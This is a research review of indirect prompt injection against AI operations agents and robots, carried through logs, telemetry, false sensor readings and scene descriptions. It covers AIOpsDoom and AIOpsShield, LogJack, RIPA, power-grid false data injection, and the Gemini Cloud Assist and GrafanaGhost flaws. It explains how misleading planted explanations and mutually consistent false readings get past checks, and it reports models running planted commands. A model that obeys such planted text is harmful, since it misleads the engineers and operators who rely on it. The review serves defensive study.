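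The number of records containing the injected text mattered less than how readable the text was. For every 100 requests, AIOpsDoom left about 75 such records on SocialNet, 22 on HotelReservation and 5 or 6 on AstronomyShop, yet the attack succeeded more often on AstronomyShop than on HotelReservation. This suggests that a few readable records help an attacker more than many damaged ones, although three applications are too few to establish a rule.

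Damaged text also accounts for much of the difference between the models. According to the counts in the preprint, the attack succeeded on SocialNet in all 30 trials with GPT-4o and 28 of 30 with GPT-4.1. On HotelReservation, it succeeded in 28 of 30 with GPT-4o and 21 of 30 with GPT-4.1.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that smarter models are safer because they are more likely to detect that repair advice does not belong in an error record. GPT-4.1 may have been better at detecting this when the record also contained many codes. But the comparison involves only two models, both from one company, and the supposedly safer model still recommended the attacker's remedy in 84% of trials.

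A utility shouldn't rely on damaged text as a defence, because an 82% success rate is high and an attacker can try again with different wording. The technician's note at the pumping station would also reach the model with its spaces and punctuation intact.

### Attacks without the usual alert

The attack also succeeded in all 10 attempts when the alert was about failed logins instead of page errors. The preprint describes this test on SocialNet, where the alert went off after 30 failed logins in 60 seconds. The researchers rewrote the false explanation to fit login failures and used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had best resisted the attack in the main trials.

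For the final paper, Pasquini and colleagues started the same kind of agent without an alert and asked it to look for problems. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials (73%). The paper describes the attacker's remedy in this test as an older version of a service in the text, but as a new software source in the table of results. Either way, the lack of an alert gives little protection to a company that runs its agent on a schedule, because the attacker can fill the logs with errors and wait for the next run.

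### Why standard injection phrases failed

The researchers also replaced the false explanations with ten standard injection phrases from public websites, followed by the same kind of harmful remedy. They tested these on SocialNet with ReAct and GPT-4o, the easiest combination to attack, and turned off GPT-4o's external safeguards so that they would not block the phrases first.

None of the ten standard phrases worked. The agent recognised an attack in 53.6% of trials, ignored the text in 42.9% and ran out of rounds in 3.6%. These percentages match 28 trials (15, 12 and 1), although testing each phrase three times should give 30. In the main experiment, misleading explanations succeeded in all 15 trials with the same application, agent and model.

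Plain overrides had also rarely worked in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, probably because developers train models to refuse them. A misleading explanation instead helps the agent finish its task, because it provides the cause and remedy the agent has to find. Two of the three injection detectors tested also missed every misleading explanation.

The preprint reproduces a Flash agent's written reasoning before and after it opened the web server's logs. Beforehand, the agent wrote that the metrics showed no clear anomaly and that it would look for routing problems, missing resources or configuration mistakes. Afterwards, it wrote that the logs showed the server did not support the current version of the encryption protocol. It noted that this matched the alert, concluded that it had found the cause and decided to submit its answer.

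The false cause did not fit the error well. The pages were returning error 404, which means that the server received a request but could not find the page. If the encryption had failed, the connection would normally have broken before the server could return a 404. In another example, the agent seems to have noticed this mismatch and explained it away, writing that the server was returning 404 errors "instead of a proper protocol or connection error". An experienced web engineer might well have rejected the diagnosis because of the mismatch.

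The misleading explanations differed from the standard phrases both in the kind of text and in how well it suited its surroundings, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers tailored the explanations to each application, but many of the standard phrases were written for chatbots. Some asked for help with a novel or told the model to play a character, and none mentioned the errors that the agent was investigating. A fairer test would have included an instruction that was tailored to the application but gave no false cause for the errors.

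### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents often added details of their own to the attacker's explanation. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server without giving its version. The agent looked up the exact version and put it in the diagnosis, so the report read as if the agent had traced the fault to that release.

In another example from the preprint, the attacker blamed an incompatibility between the server and the database. The agent added that the trouble began after a recent server restart, and said that specific traces and logs supported its conclusion. The researchers reset the application before every trial, so there probably had been a restart, but it had nothing to do with the errors.

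The preprint describes the version number as information the attacker could not obtain. This seems wrong, because the planted texts in its own failed-login test contain the same number, and the researchers generated those texts partly from a scan of the site. The final paper says only that the number was not part of the planted text in this trial. The danger doesn't depend on whether the number was secret, since the agent itself made the explanation specific.

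These additions make a false diagnosis harder to check. An engineer who looks up the version number will find it correct and may trust the rest of the report, even though a correct version number does not show that the version caused the errors. To test the diagnosis, the engineer would have to check whether encrypted connections were failing. The researchers did not study whether engineers would do this or count how often agents added true details.

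### How AIOpsShield works

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces outsiders' text with neutral labels before the agent reads it. Laura Koetzle, head of community research at RSAC, the organisation behind the study, gives three reasons it works. First, an application produces a limited set of record types that its developers defined in advance. Second, these records have a regular structure, so a program can find and remove outsiders' text. Third, the agent does not need that text to do its job. Koetzle says the first two reasons are easy to verify, but the third was not obvious and had to be tested.

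Before the agent goes into service, the defender prepares AIOpsShield by running AIOpsDoom against their own application, with a unique marker string in place of the hostile text. AIOpsShield then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker and simple variations of it, such as changes in capitalization. An attacker can control any field that contains the marker.

For each type of record that contains the marker, AIOpsShield creates a template that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones. It can derive the template directly from records in a strict format such as JSON. For looser log lines, a language model writes a search pattern. The model receives five versions of each line with different random text in place of the marker, so that the pattern does not depend on one string. A conventional program checks that the pattern matches all five versions and isolates the marker,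 and returns it to the model if it fails.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the attacker-controlled values with labels. If an attacker types a false diagnosis into the user name box, the agent reads only that "User#12" failed to log in. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one user name failed 600 times or 600 names failed once each. The original records stay in the database, where engineers can read them.

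The process produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then reran the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded.

This is a strong result against the attack they had designed, but the rerun was a weak test because the attack filled the attacker-controlled fields using AIOpsDoom, the same program the defence had used to find them. Any field that AIOpsDoom missed during preparation would probably have been missed during the attack too, but a different attacker might find it. A better test would give the application to people who had not seen the templates and ask them to get text past the defence.

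### The need for complete coverage

AIOpsShield protects the agent only from fields it has found and can parse. The researchers argue that this favours the defender, who can read the application's source code and add any inputs that AIOpsDoom missed, whereas most attackers have to explore from outside. They acknowledge that the search patterns may fail on some inputs and recommend manual checks. Telemetry with no regular structure may not match the templates at all.

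*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) notes that a log file usually contains a manageable number of message types, which suggests that a complete set of templates is possible. But it also notes that every application version, specially configured system program and supplier's add-on may write logs in its own way, and that existing parsing tools can need substantial validation. A company that updates its software every week would have to repeat the search for attacker-controlled fields each time, or a new error message could let an attacker's text through.

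The search also begins from the public interface, so it finds text that outsiders can send. At the pumping station, it would find the user name on the remote login page but could easily miss the technician's note, which staff enter through an internal program. The utility would have to add that program by hand. Otherwise, AIOpsShield would treat the note as trusted, even if an attacker had entered it from a contractor's laptop. The researchers say that their defence does not stop attackers who can tamper with the agent's other sources of data or with its tools.

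Labels also cannot stop an outside attacker from creating a misleading pattern by choosing which requests fail, how often and when. If the attacker sends 5,000 bad requests just after a software update, the agent might blame the update and recommend going back to the old version, even if it reads none of the attacker's text. This did not happen in the rerun, but the researchers had designed the attacks they used around text.

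The preprint describes an option to restore the original values in the finished diagnosis, so that an engineer can see which user or address a label stands for. But if "User#12" stands for a false explanation, that explanation then appears in the engineer's report. The preprint warns against restoring the values when another agent will read the report, because the attack could start again there. Human readers would also need to be told clearly that the restored words came from an outsider.

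### The effect on usefulness

To test whether agents need text from outsiders, Pasquini and colleagues gave a Flash agent running GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, with no attack. The agent attempted each task three times with the AIOpsShield defence and three times without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without. The researchers report no significant loss of performance from AIOpsShield.

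However, 36 runs in each group are too few to reliably detect a moderate loss, such as a drop from 50% to 30%. The agent also failed five of the twelve tasks in every run, with or without the defence, so the results on those tasks cannot show whether the defence made them harder.

Those five tasks include all three that asked for a diagnosis. The agent succeeded only at detecting, locating or repairing faults. Because it made no successful diagnosis in either group, the experiment cannot show whether AIOpsShield makes diagnosis worse. This is a serious gap because the defence is meant for agents that search for root causes.

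Another limitation is that all twelve tasks involved either a wrong port setting or an unregistered database user. Neither fault depends on what a visitor typed, so the agent did not need visitors' text. The result supports using AIOpsShield for such faults, which are common in running servers, but the researchers go further and claim that outsiders' text can be safely excluded from incident response in general.

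### When free text carries the diagnosis

Some faults cannot be diagnosed from labels. Suppose an online shop crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. With AIOpsShield, the agent would find crashes involving User#3, User#8 and User#15, with nothing to connect them. An engineer reading the original log would see O'Brien, O'Neill and D'Angelo and probably find the fault within minutes.

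The loss would be greater in a security investigation, where the outsider's text is often the main evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* concerns an agent that investigates intruders by studying how they interact with fake files in cloud storage. If visitors can write to a decoy, an intruder can put any text there, expecting a defender to read it. Replacing the text with labels would protect the agent but hide what the intruder wrote, which the decoy was partly meant to reveal.

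*Beyond Collection* (2026) measures this kind of loss by comparing raw logs with standardised versions and calculating the percentage of signs of an attack that remain detectable after the conversion. The same calculation would work for AIOpsShield. If the raw logs contained 40 detectable signs of an attack and the labelled logs contained 10, the score would be 25%. A security team could then decide whether the protection was worth the lost evidence.

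At the pumping station, the readings and pump state would pass through unchanged. But if a technician had written that the pump made a grinding noise on Tuesday, the agent would receive only a label such as "Note#7". The utility could let the agent work from the measurements and ask the operator to read the notes separately. The technician's observation would then remain available without influencing the agent, but reading the notes would take some of the operator's time.

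### Later tests on newer models

Both models in these trials are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the 180 trials on a newer one. *LogJack*, by the independent researcher Harsh Shah, is the closest later test. In April 2026, Shah gave eight models cloud logs and error reports that contained planted commands, often disguised as the documented fix for an error. The models had tools for running commands, but Shah's program intercepted the commands to prevent harm. Shah also gave the models ten harmless sets of records for comparison.

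| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

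GPT-4o's 52.5% can't be compared directly with its 96% in the earlier study. Shah counted commands that matched the planted one exactly, while Pasquini and colleagues counted recommendations with the same meaning. The texts and tasks also differed.

The two studies do agree that disguising a planted command can make an agent more likely to run it. GPT-4o resisted one obvious planted command in all five attempts, but ran another in all five when the text resembled an ordinary repair instruction. Devstral's explanation for running a planted command was that the logs documented the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious but removed only the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

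In 19.4% of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a command that Shah's program classed as dangerous but that was not the planted one. It ran no such commands on the harmless records, so the planted text may have influenced it indirectly. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on hostile ones, which suggests that some of its actions were unrelated to the attack. Shah wrote the texts by hand and did not validate the rules that classed commands as dangerous, so small differences between models may be unreliable.

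Limiting an agent's actions can help even if the agent accepts the false diagnosis. Koutidis and colleagues restrict their agent to a closed list of actions, which would prevent it from adding a new software source unless that action was on the list.

Shah also told the models to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes. Llama 3.3 70B still ran planted commands in 30% of trials, but the rate for every other model fell below 2%. Shah did not record whether the models' reports recommended the planted fix to the engineer.

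## Experiments on robot sensors and falsified measurements

AIOpsShield replaces outsiders' text in telemetry with labels but leaves the numbers unchanged, and an attacker who controls a sensor can falsify those numbers. Experiments on falsified measurements are much rarer than experiments on logs, and most involve robots whose language models choose movements from a text description of their surroundings.

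In *RIPA* (June 2026), Dorzhiev tested three routes for prompt injection into a robot: text seen by its camera, speech picked up by its microphone, and distances measured by its laser scanner. The robot was a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled machine running ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. Dorzhiev uses "prompt injection" for any manipulated input that ends up in the prompt. The term therefore includes the laser scans, which carried false measurements instead of the planted instructions used in the text and speech.

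### Orders in text and speech

In the text tests, the robot read a label on an object and the model turned the words into a movement. The normal label contained an order to go to zone A. Each hostile label mentioned zone A but added an order to go to zone B. One hostile label used a plain override, and the other two made the added order look like a system message or a specially formatted instruction. An attack succeeded if the robot moved towards zone B. Dorzhiev ran each label 100 times on each of five models.

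| Model | Parameters | Plain override | Imitated system message | Imitated instruction format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | About 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

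Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were not consistently less vulnerable. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model followed every hostile label, while two models in between resisted the plain override. These results show that size alone does not protect a model. They do not isolate the effect of size, because Dorzhiev tested only one model of each size and the models also differed in training and hosting.

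Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per condition, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed the third hostile label in all five runs of a small sample but in only 61 of 100. In 15 of the 39 failures, the model's reply arrived too late, so the model obeyed in about 72% of completed runs. But the model's randomness was turned off, and twelve of the fifteen results in the table are exactly 0% or 100%, so testing 100 different labels once each would have been more informative.

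The design also makes the attack easier than in a system that treats labels as data. This robot followed instructions on labels, so anyone able to change a label could simply have written "zone B". The test mainly shows which of two conflicting instructions a model follows.

Dorzhiev tested spoken attacks only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using a synthetic voice and automatic transcription. The attacks succeeded in 30, 30 and 29 of 30 runs, and the one failure was a late reply. The spoken version of the imitated instruction worked more often than the written one, even though transcription had destroyed its formatting. Dorzhiev also built a filter for the text and speech channels, which disguised attacks bypassed 10.2% of the time.

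The camera tests used five computer-generated images of text, all of which the text-recognition software read correctly. Real signs are harder to read because of distance, angle and lighting. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) places misleading signs in the view of models that interpret images directly. A sign that gives a vehicle an order is a planted instruction, even though it arrives through a sensor. The paper tests the attack on drone landing, autonomous driving, object tracking from the air and a real robotic vehicle, and reports that it consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

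### False distances

The laser scanner measures distances in 360 directions. A program, the robot's serialiser, groups the distances into eight sectors, takes the shortest in each and describes the result in words, for instance that an obstacle is close in front and the other sectors are clear. A second program puts this description into the system prompt as the robot's current state, and the model chooses a movement.

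The attacker in this test published false scans and wrote no text. When a scan showed open space all around, the model drove the robot forward. Dorzhiev then tried three false scans on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 times each.

| False scan | Movement the attacker wanted | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, clear elsewhere | Turn left | 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles 0.3 metres away on every side | Stop | 30 of 30 |
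| Clear ahead, obstacles 0.3 metres away elsewhere | Stop | 30 of 30 |

The model's responses were sensible even though the attacks had a 100% success rate. It is reasonable to turn away from an obstacle, or to stop when there is no way out. A real obstacle would have produced the same description, and the model should then have chosen the same movement. A conventional program with no language model would probably have done so too. These attacks count as false measurements because the model followed its proper instructions and drew a reasonable conclusion from a false scene.

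The third result is harder to interpret because the model stopped even though the way ahead was open. Dorzhiev attributes this to a "boxed-in rule" that outweighed the single clear sector. Stopping may have been too cautious, but a robot with obstacles 30 centimetres away on seven sides has some reason to stay still. If the model was wrong, it would have made the same mistake in a real space of that shape.

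Dorzhiev overstates the attacker's power in writing that control over the scan effectively becomes control over the content of the system prompt. If the description says only "clear" or "close" for each of eight sectors, the attacker can choose among 2⁸ = 256 descriptions, none of which can contain an instruction to ignore the robot's task. The attacker does control the model's information about the robot's surroundings, which can still be dangerous. A false scan showing open space could send a robot into a wall, although Dorzhiev tested only false obstacles.

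The attacker also needed a lot of access. To publish false scans, the attacker had to run a program on the robot's internal network, and the test assumed that the network did not authenticate messages. Dorzhiev admits that the same attacker could send commands directly to the motors and "trivially seize control of the robot".

He replies that false scans are stealthier than direct motor commands. A safety monitor that permits only movements chosen by the model would block a direct motor command but allow a movement based on a false scan. The logs would also look consistent, showing an obstacle followed by a sensible response. An engineer investigating why a delivery robot had stopped might conclude that someone had left a box in its way.

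This argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure stealth. It included no such monitor, and nobody examined the logs. Dorzhiev also takes the 100% success rate as evidence that the model does not check its sensor data for consistency. The model had little chance to do so, because Dorzhiev describes no second sensor to compare the scan with. The simulator's own scanner was not running either, so there was no genuine scan for the false one to contradict.

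### How false readings pass a consistency check

Engineers studied false measurements long before robots used language models. Power grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so a program estimates the grid's state from many meter readings. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011; first version 2009) showed how an attacker can change the estimate without setting off the usual alarm for bad measurements.

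Their simplified model of the grid is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the unknown state, *e* is the measurement error, and the matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state. The program finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate. A large residual means the meters disagree, so the program raises an alarm when its size exceeds a threshold.

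Suppose the attacker adds an error *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is the desired change in the estimate. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The attack leaves the residual unchanged because the false readings match a possible state of the grid, and the check only tests whether the readings agree with one another.

For example, three equally accurate pressure meters on the same pipe at the pumping station all read 4.2 bar. The state is a single pressure, every entry of *H* is 1, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. The table shows what happens when an attacker raises one, two or all three readings by 1 bar. The size of the residual is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

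| Readings (bar) | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 5.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.53 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0.82 |
| 5.2, 5.2, 4.2 | 4.87 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5.2, 5.2, 5.2 | 5.20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If each meter has a typical error of 0.1 bar and the utility accepts false alarms in 5% of checks, the threshold is about 0.24 bar. Raising one or two readings sets off the alarm, but raising all three does not. When two are raised, the unaltered reading has the largest residual, so a program that discards the reading with the largest residual would discard the unaltered one and accept 5.2 bar.

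An attacker can change the estimate for one part of a large grid by altering only a few meter readings, because each meter depends on only a few parts of the grid. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually give one chosen quantity a specific false value by compromising 10 meters.

The attacker needs to know how the grid is currently connected, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and must alter meters that are often in protected substations. The calculation also uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that experienced operators may notice a problem that the program does not detect. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) relaxes some of these requirements by studying an attacker who has no internal knowledge of the grid and can alter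 only some of its sensors.

### False descriptions of a scene

Consistency also matters when the false data are text. In August 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested attacks on the text that describes a robot's surroundings to its planning model (*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*). This text lists objects, their positions, what the robot can do with them, the stage of the task and the results of earlier actions. The attacker changes a few of these records to serve a chosen goal but does not change the user's request. In one example, the user asked for bread and the robot picked up a tomato.

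The researchers used three simulators, covering household tasks, a robot arm and indoor scenes. They counted an attack as successful at the planning stage if the model's plan adopted the attacker's goal, and at the execution stage if the goal was achieved in the simulator. Both success rates include only tasks that the robot completed correctly without an attack. For comparison, they also wrote the attacker's goals as plain commands in the state text. The table shows averages over the three simulators, calculated from the published results where the paper does not include them.

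| Planning model | Plain command, planned | False state text, planned | False state text, executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.2% | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 34.2% | 97.0% | 47.8% |

All three models were more susceptible to false descriptions than to commands. In the indoor scenes, GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in 6.7% of cases when the attack was written as a command and in 47.6% when it was written as false state text. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with false records in emails and similar data.

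About half of the attacks that changed a plan failed during execution, for instance because the robot could not reach an object. This is weak protection, because more capable robots would probably carry out more of the attacker's plans. Without an attack, the robots using DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 25% to 69% of their tasks, depending on the simulator.

The researchers also weakened the attack in the indoor scenes to find out why it worked. Planning success fell from 100% to 37.5% when the altered records no longer supported one another, and to 12.5% when the false information was in the wrong type of record. In this test, as on the power grid, false data worked best when they agreed with one another, even though a language model does not calculate a residual.

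These attacks include false object positions, which are close to false measurements, and false rules about the next stage of a task, which are close to planted instructions. The published results do not give separate success rates for each kind, so the table can't show how well false measurements would work alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can already change the state text, and do not show how an attacker would do this. In a demonstration with a real humanoid robot, they changed the text, and the robot left its route and walked towards a computer. The planner received no input from the robot's cameras, so the researchers typed in the room description by hand. The demonstration shows that a false description can redirect a real robot, but not that false sensor readings would have produced that description.

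### Agents on a simulated power grid

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) gave language-model agents falsified data from a simulated power grid. The grid supplied a local area with 26 solar installations. Requests to feed in more power came from groups of these installations, and the agent had to decide whether the extra power would push the voltage above its limit. The attacker controlled the readings that the installations sent through their manufacturers' cloud services.

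Few other meters could provide a check on these readings, so the attacker could change the estimate with hardly any effect on the residual. The usual test statistic typically rose by 0.9, but setting off the alarm required a rise of about 30. A conventional program that simulated the grid and checked for bad data approved 95% of unsafe requests under this attack.

Xia expected language models to fail in the same way, because they used the same estimate. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control. Nobody told them to compare the two sources, but they usually did. They found that the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, and they reduced the requests, rejected them or referred them to a person. In 174 decisions on unsafe requests, none of the agents pushed the voltage over the limit.

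Xia then repeated the test with a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar installations, that verification was not required. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved 1 of 29 after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place to detect the problem. Opus approved none. Three approvals out of 87 could be chance, but Haiku's two mistakes are what one would expect if the note had led it to skip verification.

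The agents' caution led them to release only 68% to 76% of the power requested, even when the request was safe and there was no attack. They also made mistakes without an attacker. When the grid's records assigned a solar installation to the wrong one of the three electrical phases, Haiku caused a violation in 4 of 23 unsafe requests and Sonnet in 1. The agents could not fully detect this error from the customers' meters because they interpreted the readings using the same faulty records.

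The conditions favoured the agents, because Xia labelled each tool's output with its source and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks. The tests covered one simulated grid and one family of models. Even so, they show that a model need not accept false measurements if it has independent information to compare them with, which the robot in *RIPA* lacked.

### What a language model adds

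False measurements were a problem before language models, but putting readings into words can make it worse. If the attacker has falsified only one of the three meters and the serialiser passes the model only the average pressure, 4.53 bar, the context no longer contains the disagreement between the meters that would have set off the alarm. The robot's serialiser lost information in a similar way when it reduced 360 distances to a description of eight sectors.

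A language model also lets an attacker support a false number with a false explanation. If the attacker raised the readings of two of the three meters, the residual alarm would still sound, but the attacker could claim in a planted note that the third meter, the accurate one, was awaiting calibration. A conventional estimator would ignore the note, but a decision-support system might repeat it to the operator as the reason for the alarm. Xia's test with a false note is the closest to this, although that note discouraged checking in general and did not identify a particular meter as faulty.

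Surveys of robot security divide these problems differently. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) concentrate on attacks on the language model's reasoning and planning, and treat attacks on low-level perception separately. False laser scans would fall mainly under perception. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures come from how the model and the machine are connected, and that studying either alone will miss them. The lost disagreement between meters at the pumping station is an example, since the sensors, the serialiser and the model could all work as designed and still give the operator a bad answer.

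### Sensors without direct tests

Xia's experiment provides direct evidence for one simulated power grid. Xia also cites a 2024 study of bad data in the input of language models for smart grids, and NRT-Bench, a test set in a simulated nuclear control room. In NRT-Bench, hostile messages over several turns led teams of models to lose critical safety functions. Because it tested manipulation through conversation, it provides little evidence about falsified instrument readings.

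Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with falsified readings from a factory or a water plant. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, includes an agent that monitors a production line and can read temperatures, pressures and flow rates, but it does not test how the agent responds to false readings.

None of the experiments described here used medical sensors. A hospital monitor might give a model related signals to compare, such as two separate measurements of a patient's pulse, but results from robots and solar installations can't show whether the model would compare them.

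## Flaws found in products and attacks observed in use

In December 2024 the American security firm Tenable told Google that an outsider could change the information Gemini Cloud Assist gave customers about their logs. This AI assistant helps companies run systems on Google's cloud. Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, describes one of the clearest public cases of indirect prompt injection through telemetry in a product.

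### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

To simulate a victim, Tenable's researchers set up a small program on Google's cloud and let anyone on the internet call it. They sent it a request with hostile text in the User-Agent header, where a browser or other program identifies itself. Google's logging service recorded the header. A researcher playing the victim then opened the log and asked Gemini about it.

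Gemini's answer included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page (a fake page that collects passwords). According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a fuller account of the research, the hostile text imitated the end of the field that contained it, so that Gemini would read the rest as an instruction rather than as part of the log entry. Imitating structure was also the most effective attack on gpt-4o-mini's log summaries.

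Pressing a button to explain the poisoned log entry triggered the attack. The victim could also trigger it without choosing that entry, by asking the kind of general question people ask during an outage, such as why an app was failing for some users, because Gemini would then search the logs itself.

The user saw a normal-looking summary containing a link. Gemini showed the full log entry, including the hostile text, only to users who clicked "Additional prompt details", which an engineer in a hurry would have had little reason to do.

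Tenable demonstrated the misleading answer and, in a video, the theft of the mock victim's password through the link. It writes that a further attack "should be possible" but did not demonstrate it. Gemini had permission to list a customer's cloud resources, so a planted instruction might have made it look up poorly protected ones and put the results into a link that would send them to the attacker. Tenable also suggests that an attacker could send the same text to every public service on Google's cloud, since the attack needs no password.

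*The Trifecta* covers two other Gemini flaws, and according to its full title, all three allowed the theft of private data. The researchers showed Gemini's browsing tool sending the mock victim's saved information to their server, but they did not show Gemini leaking any data through the log flaw.

Google confirmed the flaw in January 2025 and reported it fixed on 5 March, 76 days after Tenable's report. Tenable rated the risk medium. The fix removed clickable links from Gemini's log summaries. Users now see the full web address beside the link text, which makes a phishing link easier to spot.

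After this fix, hostile text can still enter the model's context and appear in its answer. If the attacker had planted a false diagnosis with no link, the user would have seen the same summary before and after the change. Tenable found that Gemini sometimes refuses to answer when it detects a planted instruction, so Google may have other defences, but the advisory mentions only the change to links. Tenable also doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the case shows that the attack could work on a real product but not how often.

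### A disputed flaw in Grafana

Many companies use Grafana to view their metrics, logs and other data in one place. In April 2026, the security firm Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Grafana's AI features and named it GrafanaGhost. Planted text could make Grafana's AI assistant send company data to an attacker's server. Noma had told Grafana's developers in advance, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they had already issued a fix.

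Press accounts differ on where the hostile text came from. SecurityWeek reports that the attack starts when a user interacts with a log entry. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the text is in web pages that the attacker controls, and the attack starts when the user browses logs. If the summary is right, the logs were part of the trigger but may not have contained the hostile text.

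Noma and Grafana also disagree about how serious the flaw was. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes an attack that needs no user interaction. According to daily.dev, Grafana replied that the attack required a lot of interaction and that the assistant warned the user. Noma insists that the attack took fewer than two steps and that the assistant showed no warning.

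Part of this dispute may be over wording, since one side calls opening a log ordinary work and the other calls it interaction. The factual question of whether a warning appeared matters more, because an attack that succeeds only when an engineer ignores a warning is far less dangerous than one that gives no warning. Noma told eSecurity Planet that it had not seen anyone use the flaw in a real attack.

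Both flaws, and the claimed hijacking of coding agents through fake bug reports, involve software for running computer systems. None of these disclosures concerns an assistant for industrial plants. That is weak evidence that industrial assistants are safer, because a researcher can open a cloud account in minutes but can rarely get access to a power station's control system.

### Planted text on the public web

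Researchers have looked for real attacks mainly on the public web, where anyone can search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) reports the largest count. It searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection at 1.2 billion addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The researchers found 27,860 matches for their phrases and judged that 12,075 were real attempts to instruct an AI system. Many of the others came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The real attempts were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The extra cases can't be used to estimate how common planted text is, because the researchers searched only for machines that matched their phrases.

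Most of the planted text was not an attempt to steal anything. The categories in the table overlap because one text can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Planted texts |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

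Website operators wrote 81% of the text in the Common Crawl sample, often to discourage programs that copy their pages. Visitors wrote only 1.8%, for instance in comments. The visitors' text more closely resembles injection through telemetry, where an outsider writes into someone else's records.

Almost all the planted texts (99%) told the model to abandon its task. This share is high partly because the researchers had searched for phrases that do so. Their search would have missed a web page with a misleading explanation like the false note at the pumping station, which contains no such phrase. The researchers call their totals a lower bound and say they could have missed text in other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents.

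To test whether the texts worked, they also asked 13 models to summarize pages that each contained one of 100 planted texts in one of four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and 1.1% when they kept its HTML. The HTML often shows that a sentence was hidden from human readers, which may make a model less likely to follow it. A serialiser that strips similar clues from log entries could also make attacks more likely to succeed. But the comparison is not quite fair, because about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

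### Signs of growth and of malice

Google also searched Common Crawl, in a study published the same month. It looked for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by intent, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions for AI agents to stay away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were mostly crude, and some seemed to be experiments by website owners.

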